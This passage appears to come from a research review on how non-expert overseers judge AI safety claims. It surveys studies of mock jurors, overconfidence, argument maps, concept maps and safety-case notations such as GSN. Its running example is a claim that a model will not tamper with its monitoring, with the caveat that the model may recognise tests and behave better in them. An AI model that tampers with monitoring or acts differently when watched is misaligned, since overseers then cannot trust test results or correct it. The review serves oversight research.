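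Many experiments can't show whether jurors became better at spotting invalid expert evidence or just more suspicious of all expert evidence. In one, 155 mock jurors heard invalid testimony about hair samples in a sexual assault trial. An opposing expert led to more verdicts of not guilty, and instructions from the judge made no difference. No juror heard valid testimony, so the experiment can't rule out that the opposing expert would have made jurors equally suspicious of good evidence.

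Judges' instructions have a poor record of helping jurors weigh evidence. New Jersey's courts rewrote theirs to warn jurors about the weaknesses of memory and how police can influence a witness. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson, 2015) found that the new instruction made people more skeptical of eyewitness testimony in general, but no better at telling strong testimony from weak. A general warning in a system card that tests have limits might have the same effect, because it applies equally to good and bad tests.

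Two other kinds of help have worked better. Jones and Kovera found that an opposing expert did help jurors tell sound evidence from flawed evidence when the expert used a visual demonstration that showed how each flaw undermined the conclusion. In another experiment, jurors who watched an informational video about forensic science rated poor testimony as less valid than good testimony (by 0.60 standard deviations) and less convincing (by 0.41). Jurors who hadn't seen the video rated the two about the same. The video did not affect verdicts, and special instructions from the judge had no effect on ratings or verdicts.

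### Overestimating one's own understanding

Jurors who miss a flaw have no reason to ask for help if they think they understood the study. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people easily overestimate how well they understand the way things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

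Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it, and called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again in three preregistered studies with 607 people. They also tested whether feeling powerful makes the illusion worse, which would be a problem for overseers. Feeling powerful made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on this illusion.

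One possible cause is that people confuse knowing what a device is for with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. An overseer who knows that a monitor is meant to stop a model from misbehaving may feel they understand monitoring, without knowing what the monitor has access to or how a model might get around it.

Asking overseers to explain a claim before they vote on it should therefore lower their confidence, but Rozenblit and Keil measured how people rated themselves, not whether they could tell a good mechanism from a bad one. The drop may not even reflect gaps people found in their knowledge of a particular item. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing also lowers people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things. Explaining might make overseers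 more modest about sound and unsound claims alike.

*When science becomes too easy* (Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues, 2017) compared lay people's reactions to science articles written for the public and for experts. People trusted their own judgement more after reading the popular articles and were less keen to consult someone more knowledgeable, according to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*. The researchers call this the easiness effect and suggest that a simplified article gives readers the impression that they have a nearly complete picture.

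The study had only 73 participants and found a moderate effect. Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* casts doubt on whether such results replicate. A team at the University of Cologne has since found the effect with video summaries of research. Viewers of the simpler videos understood the content better, found it more credible and felt more able to evaluate the study themselves. According to the teaching website tutor2u, a video that warned viewers about the effect beforehand did not prevent the overconfidence.

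Some of that extra confidence could be justified, since people who understand a study better may also judge it better. To find out, researchers would have to give people sound and flawed studies in both simple and difficult versions. If the simple versions raised readers' confidence more than their ability to tell sound studies from flawed ones, they would leave readers worse calibrated. For an overseer, being less inclined to consult an expert may be the greater danger, because a short, clear summary is most likely to leave out the details an expert would ask about.

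A team led by Joana Gonçalves de Sá analysed four large surveys of scientific knowledge in Europe and the United States, which together spanned 30 years. Nautilus' *A little bit of science knowledge is a dangerous thing* reports that people with a fair amount of knowledge were the most overconfident, not those with the least. A board member who has read a few popular articles about AI may belong to the overconfident group.

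### Irrelevant neuroscience

Difficult language can also make people trust an explanation more than they should. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations were good and others merely restated the finding, and some of each kind included a logically irrelevant remark about the brain. People without advanced training were more satisfied with the explanations that mentioned the brain, and the difference was larger for the bad explanations.

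*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* describes an exact replication and similar results with invented news articles. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) tested the effect again with students and in an online study. Psych Safety, a website about psychological safety, describes the effect they found as modest and says people distinguished good explanations from bad ones better than the original study had suggested.

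A meta-analysis of 60 experiments also found that irrelevant detail had a mild effect, which varied a lot between studies. The effect was stronger on ratings of how satisfying an explanation was, or how well people thought they had understood it, than on jury verdicts or ratings of how convincing the explanation was. An experiment that measures only satisfaction could therefore exaggerate how much irrelevant detail influences decisions.

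Pictures of brains seem to make articles little or no more persuasive. An early experiment had suggested otherwise, but Michael and colleagues (2013) combined its data with their own replications, which involved nearly 2,000 people, and estimated an effect so small that it might be zero. Irrelevant technical detail in a system card could plausibly affect readers as irrelevant neuroscience does, but these experiments did not test that.

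### What 500 people made of arguments about AI risk

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a survey that used arguments about AI itself. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Participants estimated how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or a severe loss of human power. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

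One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it ranked third from the bottom for raising their estimates.

All eleven arguments received average ratings between 2 and 3, and only about 45 people read each one if AI Impacts divided the 500 people evenly, so the exact ranking could easily have been different. AI Impacts calls the survey small and scrappy, and did no careful checks for errors. Still, an argument that gives no reason to fear AI should have come last by a wide margin, and it didn't.

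A rating of how compelling an argument is records only one reader's response to that argument, not whether the reader can tell sound arguments from flawed ones. If readers give a sound safety claim 4 out of 5, they may have followed the evidence, liked the style or already agreed with the conclusion. Their rating is informative only when compared with other readers' ratings of a flawed version of the same claim. In this survey, only the control had a known quality. Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe either, so a change in someone's estimate can't be judged an improvement or a mistake.

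People's ratings of the arguments didn't match what they came to believe. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. The answer format also mattered. People gave much lower estimates when they chose from ranges on buttons, and changed their estimates more often when they used a slider.

Counterarguments influenced readers more than the arguments did. In the first round, AI Impacts listed objections under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. In the largest round, which had no objections, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. AI Impacts did not compare good objections with bad ones, so readers may have been right to give the objections weight, or they may have reacted to the mere presence of objections.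 A caveat printed next to a safety claim could likewise make readers more doubtful whether or not it is relevant.

### Judging the source instead of the content

Perhaps lay people shouldn't try to judge the content of expert claims at all. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, accepts that people understand the world much less well than they think, but argues that they can evaluate and rely on the division of intellectual labour. For example, someone who can't repair a car can still work out who could. Similarly, an overseer might do better to ask who ran the tests, what they stood to gain and what would happen to them if they lied.

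*Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) provides some of the best evidence on how lay people weigh expert advice. Participants had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a maths problem, gaining 50 cents if right and losing 50 cents if wrong. Before each problem, the experimenters showed the correct answer to two other participants, who acted as experts and recommended an answer. One expert earned money when people answered correctly and the other when they answered incorrectly. Everybody knew this, but the people answering didn't know which expert was which, and both experts were free to lie.

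After hearing from the two experts, people with low maths scores still did worse than those with high scores. But the gap closed when experts paid a penalty for lying, when the experimenters might check their statements, or when the experts could exchange reasons for their answers. With eleven people answering, the hostile expert could earn $5.50 by misleading them all. A $15 penalty turned that gain into a $9.50 loss, while telling the truth could cost the expert at most $5.50, so people could trust both experts without understanding the problem. Penalties as small as $1 could also close the gap, even though lying might still have been profitable.

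These arrangements were less successful at raising performance on difficult problems to the level of easy ones. The experts also knew the right answer and only had to decide whether to reveal it. A developer's staff, however, may sincerely believe a safety claim that rests on poor tests. California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk works like the penalty for lying, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which can still be wrong.

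Simple signs of a good source have proved unreliable in court experiments. Attorneys rated a study as more reliable when other scientists accepted it, but did not notice whether it had a control group. Among the 223 mock jurors in the child abuse case, publication in a respected journal did not raise ratings of the evidence. When the defence expert's study lacked a control group, publication hurt the defence by making jurors think the defendant more likely to be guilty. In the AI Impacts survey, the argument that experts take the risk seriously was the least effective at raising people's estimates.

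In a study by Salerno and colleagues, juries were more likely to reach the verdict that the sound experiment supported when jurors who already favoured that verdict talked more about the experts' credentials and fees. But the researchers had given both experts similar credentials and fees, so jurors could not tell from these details which expert was right. Discussing them helped jurors who had already judged the content correctly to persuade the others, and would presumably have helped mistaken jurors in the same way.

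Chorn and Kovera cite evidence that mock jurors are less critical of a study when they encounter it in a trial than when they read it elsewhere, apparently because they assume the court has checked it. But the judges in the experiments admitted flawed studies about as readily as sound ones. A board may likewise trust a safety case too much because a reviewer has approved it, unless the board knows how often that reviewer catches flaws.

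## Experiments comparing prose, outlines and argument maps

Most mock jurors who missed a flaw could describe the study correctly but did not see how the flaw weakened its conclusion. Argument maps might help because they show how statements connect, which readers of prose often have to work out themselves.

### Turning a paragraph into a map

An argument map shows the main claim in a box at the top and each reason or objection in its own box, beneath the statement it supports or disputes. Arrows with labels such as "because" or "but" join the boxes. Reasons are often green and objections red. Software makes maps quicker to draw, but the textbook chapter *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning* points out that the software doesn't check whether the argument is valid.

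Take the monitoring claim as a short paragraph: "The model is unlikely to tamper with its monitoring. In 300 tests it had the opportunity and never did. An expert reviewed the tests and agreed. The model may be able to recognise when it is in a test." Here is a map of it, with indentation in place of boxes and arrows:

- The model is unlikely to tamper with its monitoring
  - *because* in 300 tests it had the opportunity and never did
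    - *but* the model may recognise tests and behave better in them
  - *because* an expert reviewed the tests and agreed
    - *but* the expert may have had no other evidence

The mapmaker filled in two of the steps that the paragraph leaves out, and also had to decide where to put the caveat. It would look like one objection against two reasons if it were directly under the main claim, but readers can see that the 300 results may be worth little if it is under the tests. A developer who draws the map makes these choices for the overseer.

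An argument map without its boxes and arrows is an outline, so researchers have to compare maps with outlines as well as with prose to find out whether the drawing itself helps.

### Reading a map instead of prose

In 2010 Dwyer and his supervisors, Michael Hogan and Ian Stewart, gave 400 first-year psychology students in Galway ten minutes to learn an argument about whether computers can think, taken from a map by Robert Horn. Each student read the argument as prose, a black-and-white map or a coloured map, in a version with either 30 or 50 statements.

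The students then handed in the material and took two tests. In the recall test, they read statements from the argument, each followed by "because" or "but", and had to write in the missing reason or objection. In the comprehension test, they had to decide whether each of 12 statements supported or opposed the claim that computers can think. The table shows the average scores.

| Material | Recall out of 28, 30 propositions | Recall out of 28, 50 propositions | Comprehension out of 12, 30 propositions | Comprehension out of 12, 50 propositions |
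|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 6.36 | 2.76 | 7.28 | 6.45 |
| Black-and-white map | 7.60 | 4.28 | 6.86 | 6.86 |
| Coloured map | 7.87 | 5.13 | 6.47 | 6.74 |

Map readers recalled more than prose readers, by about 0.3 standard deviations, and colour made no significant difference. The best group scored only 28% on the recall test. The test's layout may have favoured map readers, because it used the words "because" and "but", which argument maps use as labels.

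The maps did not improve comprehension. Participants had to identify which side of the argument each statement was on. Guessing would give an average score of 6 out of 12, and no group averaged more than 7.28. This matters more for overseers than the recall result, because a map is supposed to make it obvious which side each statement is on.

Dwyer suggests that the students concentrated on memorising because they knew a test was coming, and that one introductory lecture gave them too little practice with maps. The test may also have been too hard to show a small benefit. But students with better verbal reasoning scored higher on it, so they weren't just guessing.

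Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart repeated their comparison with 131 students and the 30-proposition version in *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (2013). Some students worked in a lecture hall and others alone in a booth. Map readers scored higher than prose readers for recall in both settings (7.97 against 5.80 on average in the hall and 6.18 against 4.29 in the booths). They scored slightly lower for comprehension (6.58 against 7.08 in the hall and 6.54 against 7.44 in the booths), but those differences could easily be due to chance.

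The researchers had expected maps to help most with longer arguments, which put more load on working memory. But in 2010, maps improved recall by about the same amount for arguments of 30 and 50 propositions, and students remembered much less of the longer argument in every format. A system card of 200 or 300 pages contains far more than 50 propositions. A map of the whole card would probably be too large to be practical, so a developer would have to choose which claims to map.

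An overseer can also keep the document open, and so gains less from better recall than a student in a test does.

### Making maps, outlines and summaries

In another experiment in the 2013 paper, 136 students spent five minutes reading a 30-proposition text about a US Supreme Court decision upholding the right to bear arms. Then, for 20 minutes, one group filled in 12 blank boxes in an argument map of the text, another filled in 12 blank lines in an outline, and the third summarised the text on an empty page. In a recall test straight afterwards, the map group averaged 9.42 out of 24, the outline group 7.76 and the summary group 4.84.

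The map and outline groups both did better than the summary group. The difference between the map and outline groups was not statistically significant, but it was more than half as large as the difference between the outline and summary groups, so maps could still have a modest advantage over outlines. The comparison with summaries was less fair because the map and outline groups received a structure with 18 of the 30 propositions already in place, while the summary group had to organise the argument unaided. Dwyer and colleagues also dropped students who had done less than a third of the exercise, which may have left the groups unequally motivated. They did not test comprehension.

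Dwyer and colleagues think the hierarchy may matter more than the spatial layout. They cite earlier experiments in which people recalled well-organised material better than similar material in random order. In a 1982 experiment, students trained to write outlines recalled more of what they read. In a 1986 one, sixth-graders learned to put the main ideas of a passage in boxes around a central topic, with supporting points listed underneath. They remembered more than classmates who reread the passage or answered questions about it.

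A developer might therefore get much of a map's memory benefit by putting each reason under the claim it supports and each caveat under the result it weakens. This takes almost no extra work, and readers don't have to learn a new kind of diagram.

The University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Learning with concept maps* describes a 2026 study by Amante and colleagues in which writing summaries led to the weakest learning and the least useful discussion between students. The university advises teachers to have students draw a map alone, then agree on a shared one with a partner.

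### What the larger literature on concept maps adds

Far more experiments have studied concept maps than argument maps. In a concept map, each box contains a concept and each line describes how two concepts are related. A concept map might show that a monitor watches a model, but it wouldn't normally show whether 300 tests are good evidence about the model. These experiments can therefore show whether diagrams help people learn, but not whether diagrams help them judge arguments.

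Nesbit and Adesope's *Learning With Concept and Knowledge Maps* (2006) combined 55 studies with 5,818 participants. It reports effect sizes as *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a small correction for sample size. Reading a map had an average effect of 0.37 compared with other materials. If scores follow a bell curve, the average map reader would do better than about 64% of the comparison group.

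The average for making maps was 0.82. Much of this came from studies in Nigeria and Egypt, where the average was 1.45 and making maps was usually compared with a lecture to a large class. The average in the United States and Canada was 0.47.

Schroeder, Nesbit and colleagues (2017) updated the analysis in *Studying and Constructing Concept Maps*, using 142 results from 11,814 participants. They found an average effect of 0.43 for reading maps and 0.72 for making them. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning with concept maps* (2023), a German review for teachers, breaks these averages down by what the comparison group did. The table shows its figures next to the earlier ones, with the number of results in parentheses.

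| Comparison | Nesbit and Adesope | Schroeder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a map or reading prose | 0.39 (29) | 0.29 (39) |
| Reading a map or using an outline or list | 0.28 (10) | 0.72 for outlines (2), 0.43 for lists (13) |
| Making a map or attending a lecture or discussion | 0.74 (10) | 1.05 (32) |
| Making a map or writing prose or an outline | 0.19 (7) | 0.48 for prose (10), 0.40 for outlines (6) |

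The 2006 figures for making maps cover only the United States and Canada. In the 2017 analysis, some of the outline groups read outlines instead of writing them.

In the later analysis, the averages for making maps and reading maps come from different comparisons, so they don't show that people learn more from making a map than from reading one. Of the 75 results for making maps, 32 used a lecture or discussion as the alternative, compared with only 5 of the 67 results for reading maps, and a lecture is easy to outperform. An older analysis of 18 classroom studies, which Nesbit and Adesope describe, found a larger effect for maps that teachers had prepared (0.59, from only three studies) than for maps that students made (0.42).

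The advantage over outlines is also uncertain. Nesbit and Adesope found an effect of 0.19 for making maps instead of writing prose or outlines. They doubt that an effect below 0.2 matters much in teaching, and suggest that experimenters' bias could produce one that small. The later analysis gives larger figures, but the largest, 0.72 for reading a map instead of using an outline, is based on two results. Maps probably help people remember a little more than outlines do, though a good outline may work nearly as well.

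Two other findings in the 2006 analysis suggest that overseers would benefit less than these averages imply. In six studies that tested main ideas and details separately, the effect of reading a map was 0.60 for main ideas but only 0.20 for details, which can easily include caveats. The effect was 0.44 for students with low verbal ability and −0.33 for those with high verbal ability, though each of these two figures rests on just two results and the negative one could be due to chance. If maps mainly help weaker readers, many legislators and board members may gain little from them, because they read complicated documents for a living.

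Most studies of map reading tested memory. Of the 40 results that Nesbit and Adesope collected for reading maps, 33 came from tests of retention alone. Only one came from a test solely of transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to something new.

### Memory after a week or two

In the remaining experiment in the 2013 paper, 286 students spent 15 minutes studying either a prose version or a map of an argument that aggression has biological causes. They took a recall test immediately, and 199 of them took it again a week later. The delayed test is relevant because a board may vote on a safety case several days after its members read it. The averages below are out of 24.

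| Length of argument | When tested | Prose | Map | Advantage of map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 propositions | Immediately | 7.76 | 10.83 | 3.07 |
| 30 propositions | A week later | 6.28 | 7.58 | 1.30 |
| 50 propositions | Immediately | 5.26 | 6.47 | 1.21 |
| 50 propositions | A week later | 3.94 | 4.05 | 0.11 |

After a week, the difference between map and prose was no longer significant. Dwyer and colleagues had predicted the opposite, based on dual coding theory.

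The dropouts make the result for the longer argument less reliable. Of the 77 students who read the longer map, 36 did not take the second test, compared with 25 of the 81 who read the longer prose version. If the missing map readers had better or worse memories than those who stayed, the comparison would be biased. But the advantage also shrank for the shorter argument, where about a fifth of each group dropped out.

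People may benefit for longer if they build an argument map from memory. For a doctoral thesis, Liu had 120 university students read a text about wind power (*Retrieval-based argument mapping promotes learning transfer*). One group then reread it, another twice wrote down whatever they could remember, and a third built an argument map without looking at the text. All of them returned within two weeks for three tests.

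The mapping group recalled no more than the others, but they did better on short-answer questions that required them to apply what they had learned, and on an essay in which they had to argue a position. Dwyer, by contrast, found that reading maps improved recall but not comprehension. One reason for the difference may be that Liu's mapping group had practised arranging arguments, which helps in writing an argumentative essay. No group in the experiment read a finished map, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the map itself and how much from building it.

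Blunt and Karpicke, in *Learning With Retrieval-Based Concept Mapping*, tried to separate the effect of format from the effort of remembering by having students write paragraphs or draw concept maps, either with the text in front of them or from memory. Recalling a text by drawing a map seems to be about as effective as recalling it in writing. Mayrhofer, Kuhbandner and Frischholz argue in *Re-examining the testing effect as a learning strategy* that the apparent advantage of recalling a text over ordinary concept mapping comes from the design of the experiments.

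*Effectiveness of computer-assisted argument mapping for comprehension, recall, and retention* (2018) describes an experiment with 120 Iranian students of English. Those who used mapping software did better on all three measures than those who mapped with pen and paper, including when tested again within two weeks. The experiment had no prose group, so it doesn't show whether maps are better than prose.

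If Liu's result holds for safety claims, a board could ask its members to sketch the argument from memory before they vote. Members who found they couldn't say what the caveat applies to could then look it up before voting. But Liu's students were not looking for flaws, so sketching might help members explain a safety claim without helping them reject a bad one.

### Learning to map arguments

People may need to practise with argument maps before they benefit from them. In *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (2011), Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart divided 81 psychology students between a course that used argument maps, a course that used outlines and a control group. According to Dwyer's thesis, students in both six-week courses did better than the control group at inductive reasoning, which means drawing probable conclusions from evidence. This benefit was therefore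 not specific to maps.

Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart then moved the mapping course online and extended it to eight weeks (*An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking*, 2012). In a study of 74 students, they compared it with no teaching. Those who took the course did better on critical thinking overall and on analysing arguments. Because no group took a different course, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the maps.

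*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) provides the most encouraging evidence. First-year students at Princeton spent a 12-week seminar mapping the arguments in extracts from philosophy papers, with individual feedback every week. They answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, before and after the seminar. Their scores improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than those of students who had not taken it. For comparison, Clearing House Unterricht (2023) gives an average effect of 0.30 for teaching critical thinking in general.

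The LSAT also resembles an overseer's task more than a memory test does. In its logical reasoning questions, people find the flaw in a short argument, identify what it assumes, or choose the fact that would weaken it most. Someone who has learned to do this with unfamiliar topics might well notice that recognising tests undermines all 300 results.

However, Cullen and colleagues did not assign students to the seminar at random. Students who choose a course on analysing arguments may be keener to get better at it, and might have improved more anyway. The weekly feedback could also explain part of the improvement, even without the maps. Boggess and Bendit-Shtull reanalysed the data in *Analysis of Argument Visualization Study* to examine whether the seminar caused the improvement.

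van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, makes the case for mapping courses, but van Gelder develops mapping software and so has an interest in the answer. He cites a review of 117 attempts to teach critical thinking at college, which found that it can be taught but that the gains varied widely with the method. *Charting the field* (2025), a recent review of research on drawing arguments, notes that many studies suggest benefits for reasoning and writing, but also that researchers still need to bring the evidence together.

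Few overseers have 12 weeks for a seminar like Princeton's. The Princeton students also learned to take an argument apart and map it themselves, whereas a busy official would more likely receive a finished map from the developer whose claim is in question. A trained reader might notice that such a map lacks an objection about test recognition, but an untrained reader is in much the same position as Dwyer's students, who had a complete map for ten minutes and could barely tell which statements supported the claim and which opposed it.

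## Experiments on tables, diagrams and safety-case notations

Safety engineers were drawing diagrams much like argument maps long before anyone proposed safety cases for AI. The most popular kind is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. A developer may well use GSN for an AI model's safety case, and overseers would then have to judge the case from a kind of diagram they have never learned to read.

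### How GSN and Claims-Arguments-Evidence work

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, a group of engineers and researchers, maintains the rules of GSN. The current version is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The term "assurance case" covers safety cases and similar arguments about, for example, security. GSN has six main elements.

| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
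| Goal | Rectangle | A claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goals below support the goal above |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to a piece of evidence |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | A definition or background that readers need to interpret a goal or strategy |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why the author considers a goal or strategy acceptable |

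Arrows with solid heads run from a goal down to whatever supports it. Arrows with hollow heads link a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows must not form a loop, so no claim can support itself. A hollow diamond under a goal means the author has left that part of the argument undeveloped.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence, which Bloomfield and colleagues described in 1998, has three main elements. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) explains that a claim corresponds to a goal in GSN, an argument to a strategy, and evidence to a solution. Someone who can read one notation can therefore follow most of the other.

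### The monitoring claim in three formats

Here is the claim about 300 tests in GSN, with words and indentation in place of shapes and arrows:

- Goal 1: The model is unlikely to tamper with its monitoring.
  - Context: "Monitoring" means the software and staff that watch the model and can stop it.
  - Strategy: Argue from the model's behaviour in tests and from an expert's review.
    - Assumption: The model behaves in real use as it does in tests.
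    - Goal 2: The model does not tamper when it has the opportunity.
      - Solution: Records of 300 tests without tampering.
    - Goal 3: An expert agrees with the developer's conclusion.
      - Solution: The expert's review of the tests.

The same argument also fits in a table. Heavner and Holloway (2017), in *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, proposed a layout that starts with the lowest claims and works up to the main one:

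| Label | Conclusion | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | The model does not tamper when it has the opportunity | By examining the records of 300 tests, in which it never tampered |
| M2 | An expert agrees with the developer's conclusion | By examining the expert's review of the tests |
| M3 | The model is unlikely to tamper with its monitoring | Assuming that the model behaves in real use as it does in tests, and based on M1 and M2 |

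The third version is structured prose, one of five written formats that Holloway, in *Safety Case Notations*, sketched in 2008. The writer uses ordinary sentences but has to name each part of the argument:

"The main claim is that the model is unlikely to tamper with its monitoring. Two sub-claims support it. Sub-claim 1 is that the model does not tamper when it has the opportunity, and the evidence is 300 tests in which it never did. Sub-claim 2 is that an expert agrees with the developer's conclusion, and the evidence is the expert's review of the tests. Both sub-claims support the main claim only on the assumption that the model behaves in real use as it does in tests."

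All three versions turn the developer's caveat into an assumption. The developer wrote that the model may recognise tests, which gives readers a reason to doubt the results. The assumption is that the results carry over to real use, and it leaves out the reason for doubt. An overseer who doesn't know that an oval marked A contains an unsupported statement could mistake the assumption for a finding.

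The 2021 version of GSN has an extension for drawing objections to an argument, so a developer could put the original caveat back into the diagram, but the rules don't require it.

### Finding facts in tables and diagrams

The best experiments on tables and diagrams come from computer security. Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, in *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, tested how well people could find information about possible attacks. In one attack, a criminal sends fake emails to the users of a healthcare network, exploits their lack of security awareness and gains access to confidential data.

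The table, based on a template from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, had one row for each attack and columns for the attacker, the weakness, the harm, its likelihood and the countermeasures. The diagram used CORAS, a notation that represents the same things with icons linked by arrows. The designers of CORAS drew the diagrams and checked the questions, so the test was fair to the diagrams. Some of the researchers had also invented their own diagram method and had expected diagrams to do better.

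In the first study, 69 computing students in Italy and Brazil used either the table or the diagram. In the second, 83 students and graduates in Italy used a table for one set of risks and a diagram for another. People had about 40 minutes to answer 12 questions and could look at the material while answering.

*Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models* (Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi, 2017) reports a third experiment, with 61 professionals who averaged more than nine years of work experience. The column headings in the earlier tables contained words such as "threat" that also appeared in the questions, while the diagrams had only icons. The researchers therefore added a third format, a diagram with written labels instead of icons. The table was used by 21 professionals, the labelled diagram by 20 and the icon diagram by 20.

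The researchers scored each answer for precision and completeness. Precision is the share of the items a person listed that were correct. Completeness, which the researchers call "recall", is the share of all the correct items that the person listed. If a question has five correct items and someone lists four items, three of them correct, precision is 75% and completeness is 60%.

They measured the difficulty of a question by adding up three counts:

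difficulty = pieces of information given + relationships to trace + judgements to make

The question "Which vulnerabilities can lead to this unwanted incident?" scores 2 because it gives one piece of information and involves one relationship. A question that scores 5 asks for the least serious consequence of the incidents that a hacker can cause and a particular countermeasure can prevent. It gives two pieces of information (the hacker and the countermeasure), involves two relationships, and requires one judgement, about which consequence is least serious.

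The table below averages the published scores for individual questions. Simple questions are those with a difficulty of 2.

| Participants and format | Precision, simple | Completeness, simple | Precision, harder | Completeness, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, table | 97% | 95% | 81% | 84% |
| First study, icon diagram | 83% | 80% | 78% | 68% |
| Second study, table | 95% | 94% | 91% | 86% |
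| Second study, icon diagram | 80% | 70% | 80% | 67% |
| Professionals, table | 95% | 95% | 89% | 90% |
| Professionals, labelled diagram | 85% | 83% | 79% | 77% |
| Professionals, icon diagram | 69% | 62% | 62% | 58% |

Tables did better on every measure. Across all questions, completeness was 89% with tables and 73% with diagrams in the first study, and 88% and 68% in the second. Labunets and colleagues estimate that people with diagrams gave about one more wrong answer in every ten and missed one more important item in every five. They consider this unacceptable for some kinds of risk analysis.

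In the first study, tables had a slightly smaller advantage on harder questions. Among the professionals, difficulty made no statistically significant difference with any format. Each of the later experiments had only two simple questions, so they are a weak test of how difficulty matters.

The experiment with professionals had a more serious problem, because five of the 12 questions for the diagrams mistakenly used terms from the table. Labunets and colleagues had to discard those questions for everyone, and the confusion may still have affected how people with diagrams answered the other seven. The experiment also lost most of its participants before the end.

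The benefit of written labels is less certain than the benefit of tables. The labelled diagram matched the table for precision, within the margin the researchers had set, but was significantly worse for completeness. It scored higher than the icon diagram for completeness, but the difference did not meet the stricter significance threshold used for multiple comparisons.

For all of these questions, participants had to find information in front of them. Overseers sometimes have the same task, and a table is probably the best choice for it. But nobody in these experiments had to decide whether the risk assessment was any good. The participants also had more technical training than most overseers. Many of the students had taken courses that taught this kind of diagram, and 44% of the professionals had doctorates.

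### Why tables did better

These results were hard to explain with Vessey's theory of cognitive fit, which holds that the best format depends on the question. Vessey had argued that graphs suit questions about relationships, and these questions were about how attackers, weaknesses and harms are related.

Labunets and colleagues kept the theory but changed their view of what a table can express. A row also represents a relationship, because it links an attacker to a weakness and a harm. To find the most serious harm a criminal can do to confidential data, someone looks down one column for the criminal and reads across each matching row. There may be several such rows, but each is easy to follow.

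In the diagram, the criminal appears only once, with several paths leading away. Finding the first harm is about as easy as in the table, but to find the second, the reader has to go back to a fork and follow another branch, which is easy to miss. This would explain why people with diagrams fell further behind on completeness than on precision.

The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. They suggest asking questions about increasingly complex relationships. If the explanation is right, people should do better with diagrams than with tables once they can no longer find the answer by reading along rows, though both formats would fail if the material became too large.

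Safety cases may contain such relationships. In GSN, one piece of evidence can support several goals, and one assumption can affect many branches. To follow these links in a table, readers have to move from row to row. If the revised theory is right, a diagram could make it easier to see that one doubt affects a whole argument, even though a table is better for looking up test results.

### Diagrams that people like but don't need

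People often prefer diagrams that do not help them. Labunets and colleagues summarise several examples. In 2013, 28 master's students rated diagrams above tables for risk assessment, although diagrams were better only for identifying threats and tables were better for choosing countermeasures. In 2014, another 29 students preferred diagrams even though the format made no difference to the quality of their work. In an experiment by Sharafi and colleagues, people understood software requirements equally well from text and diagrams, and preferred the diagrams even though using them took longer.

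This preference isn't universal. In a later experiment, 83 master's students rated the two formats equally and did equally good work with both. The professionals found the table easiest to understand, rating it 4.33 out of 5, against 3.75 for the labelled diagram and 3.50 for the icon diagram. The faulty questions may have lowered the diagrams' ratings. The two studies with 69 and 83 participants also report equal ratings for tables and diagrams, but the published averages are identical to two decimal places for all eight rating questions in both studies, which looks like a copying error.

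A developer who chooses a format by asking readers which they prefer could therefore choose badly. Labunets and colleagues go further and conclude that diagrams don't help people produce or understand this kind of material, and that industry is right to use tables and text.

In five experiments with 112 people, Abrahão and colleagues found that readers understood software requirements better when the written description came with diagrams of how the system's parts interact. Stålhane and Sindre asked people to find hazards, which is closer to an overseer's task than looking up facts. Written descriptions helped more with hazards in what the system did and how people used it, while diagrams helped more with hazards in its internal workings.

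Diagrams may also suit only people who know how to read them. Ottensooser and colleagues compared written descriptions of business processes with diagrams. Everyone understood the text well, but only students with a good knowledge of the notation understood the diagrams well. Most overseers, like the other students, would lack that knowledge.

### The case for GSN

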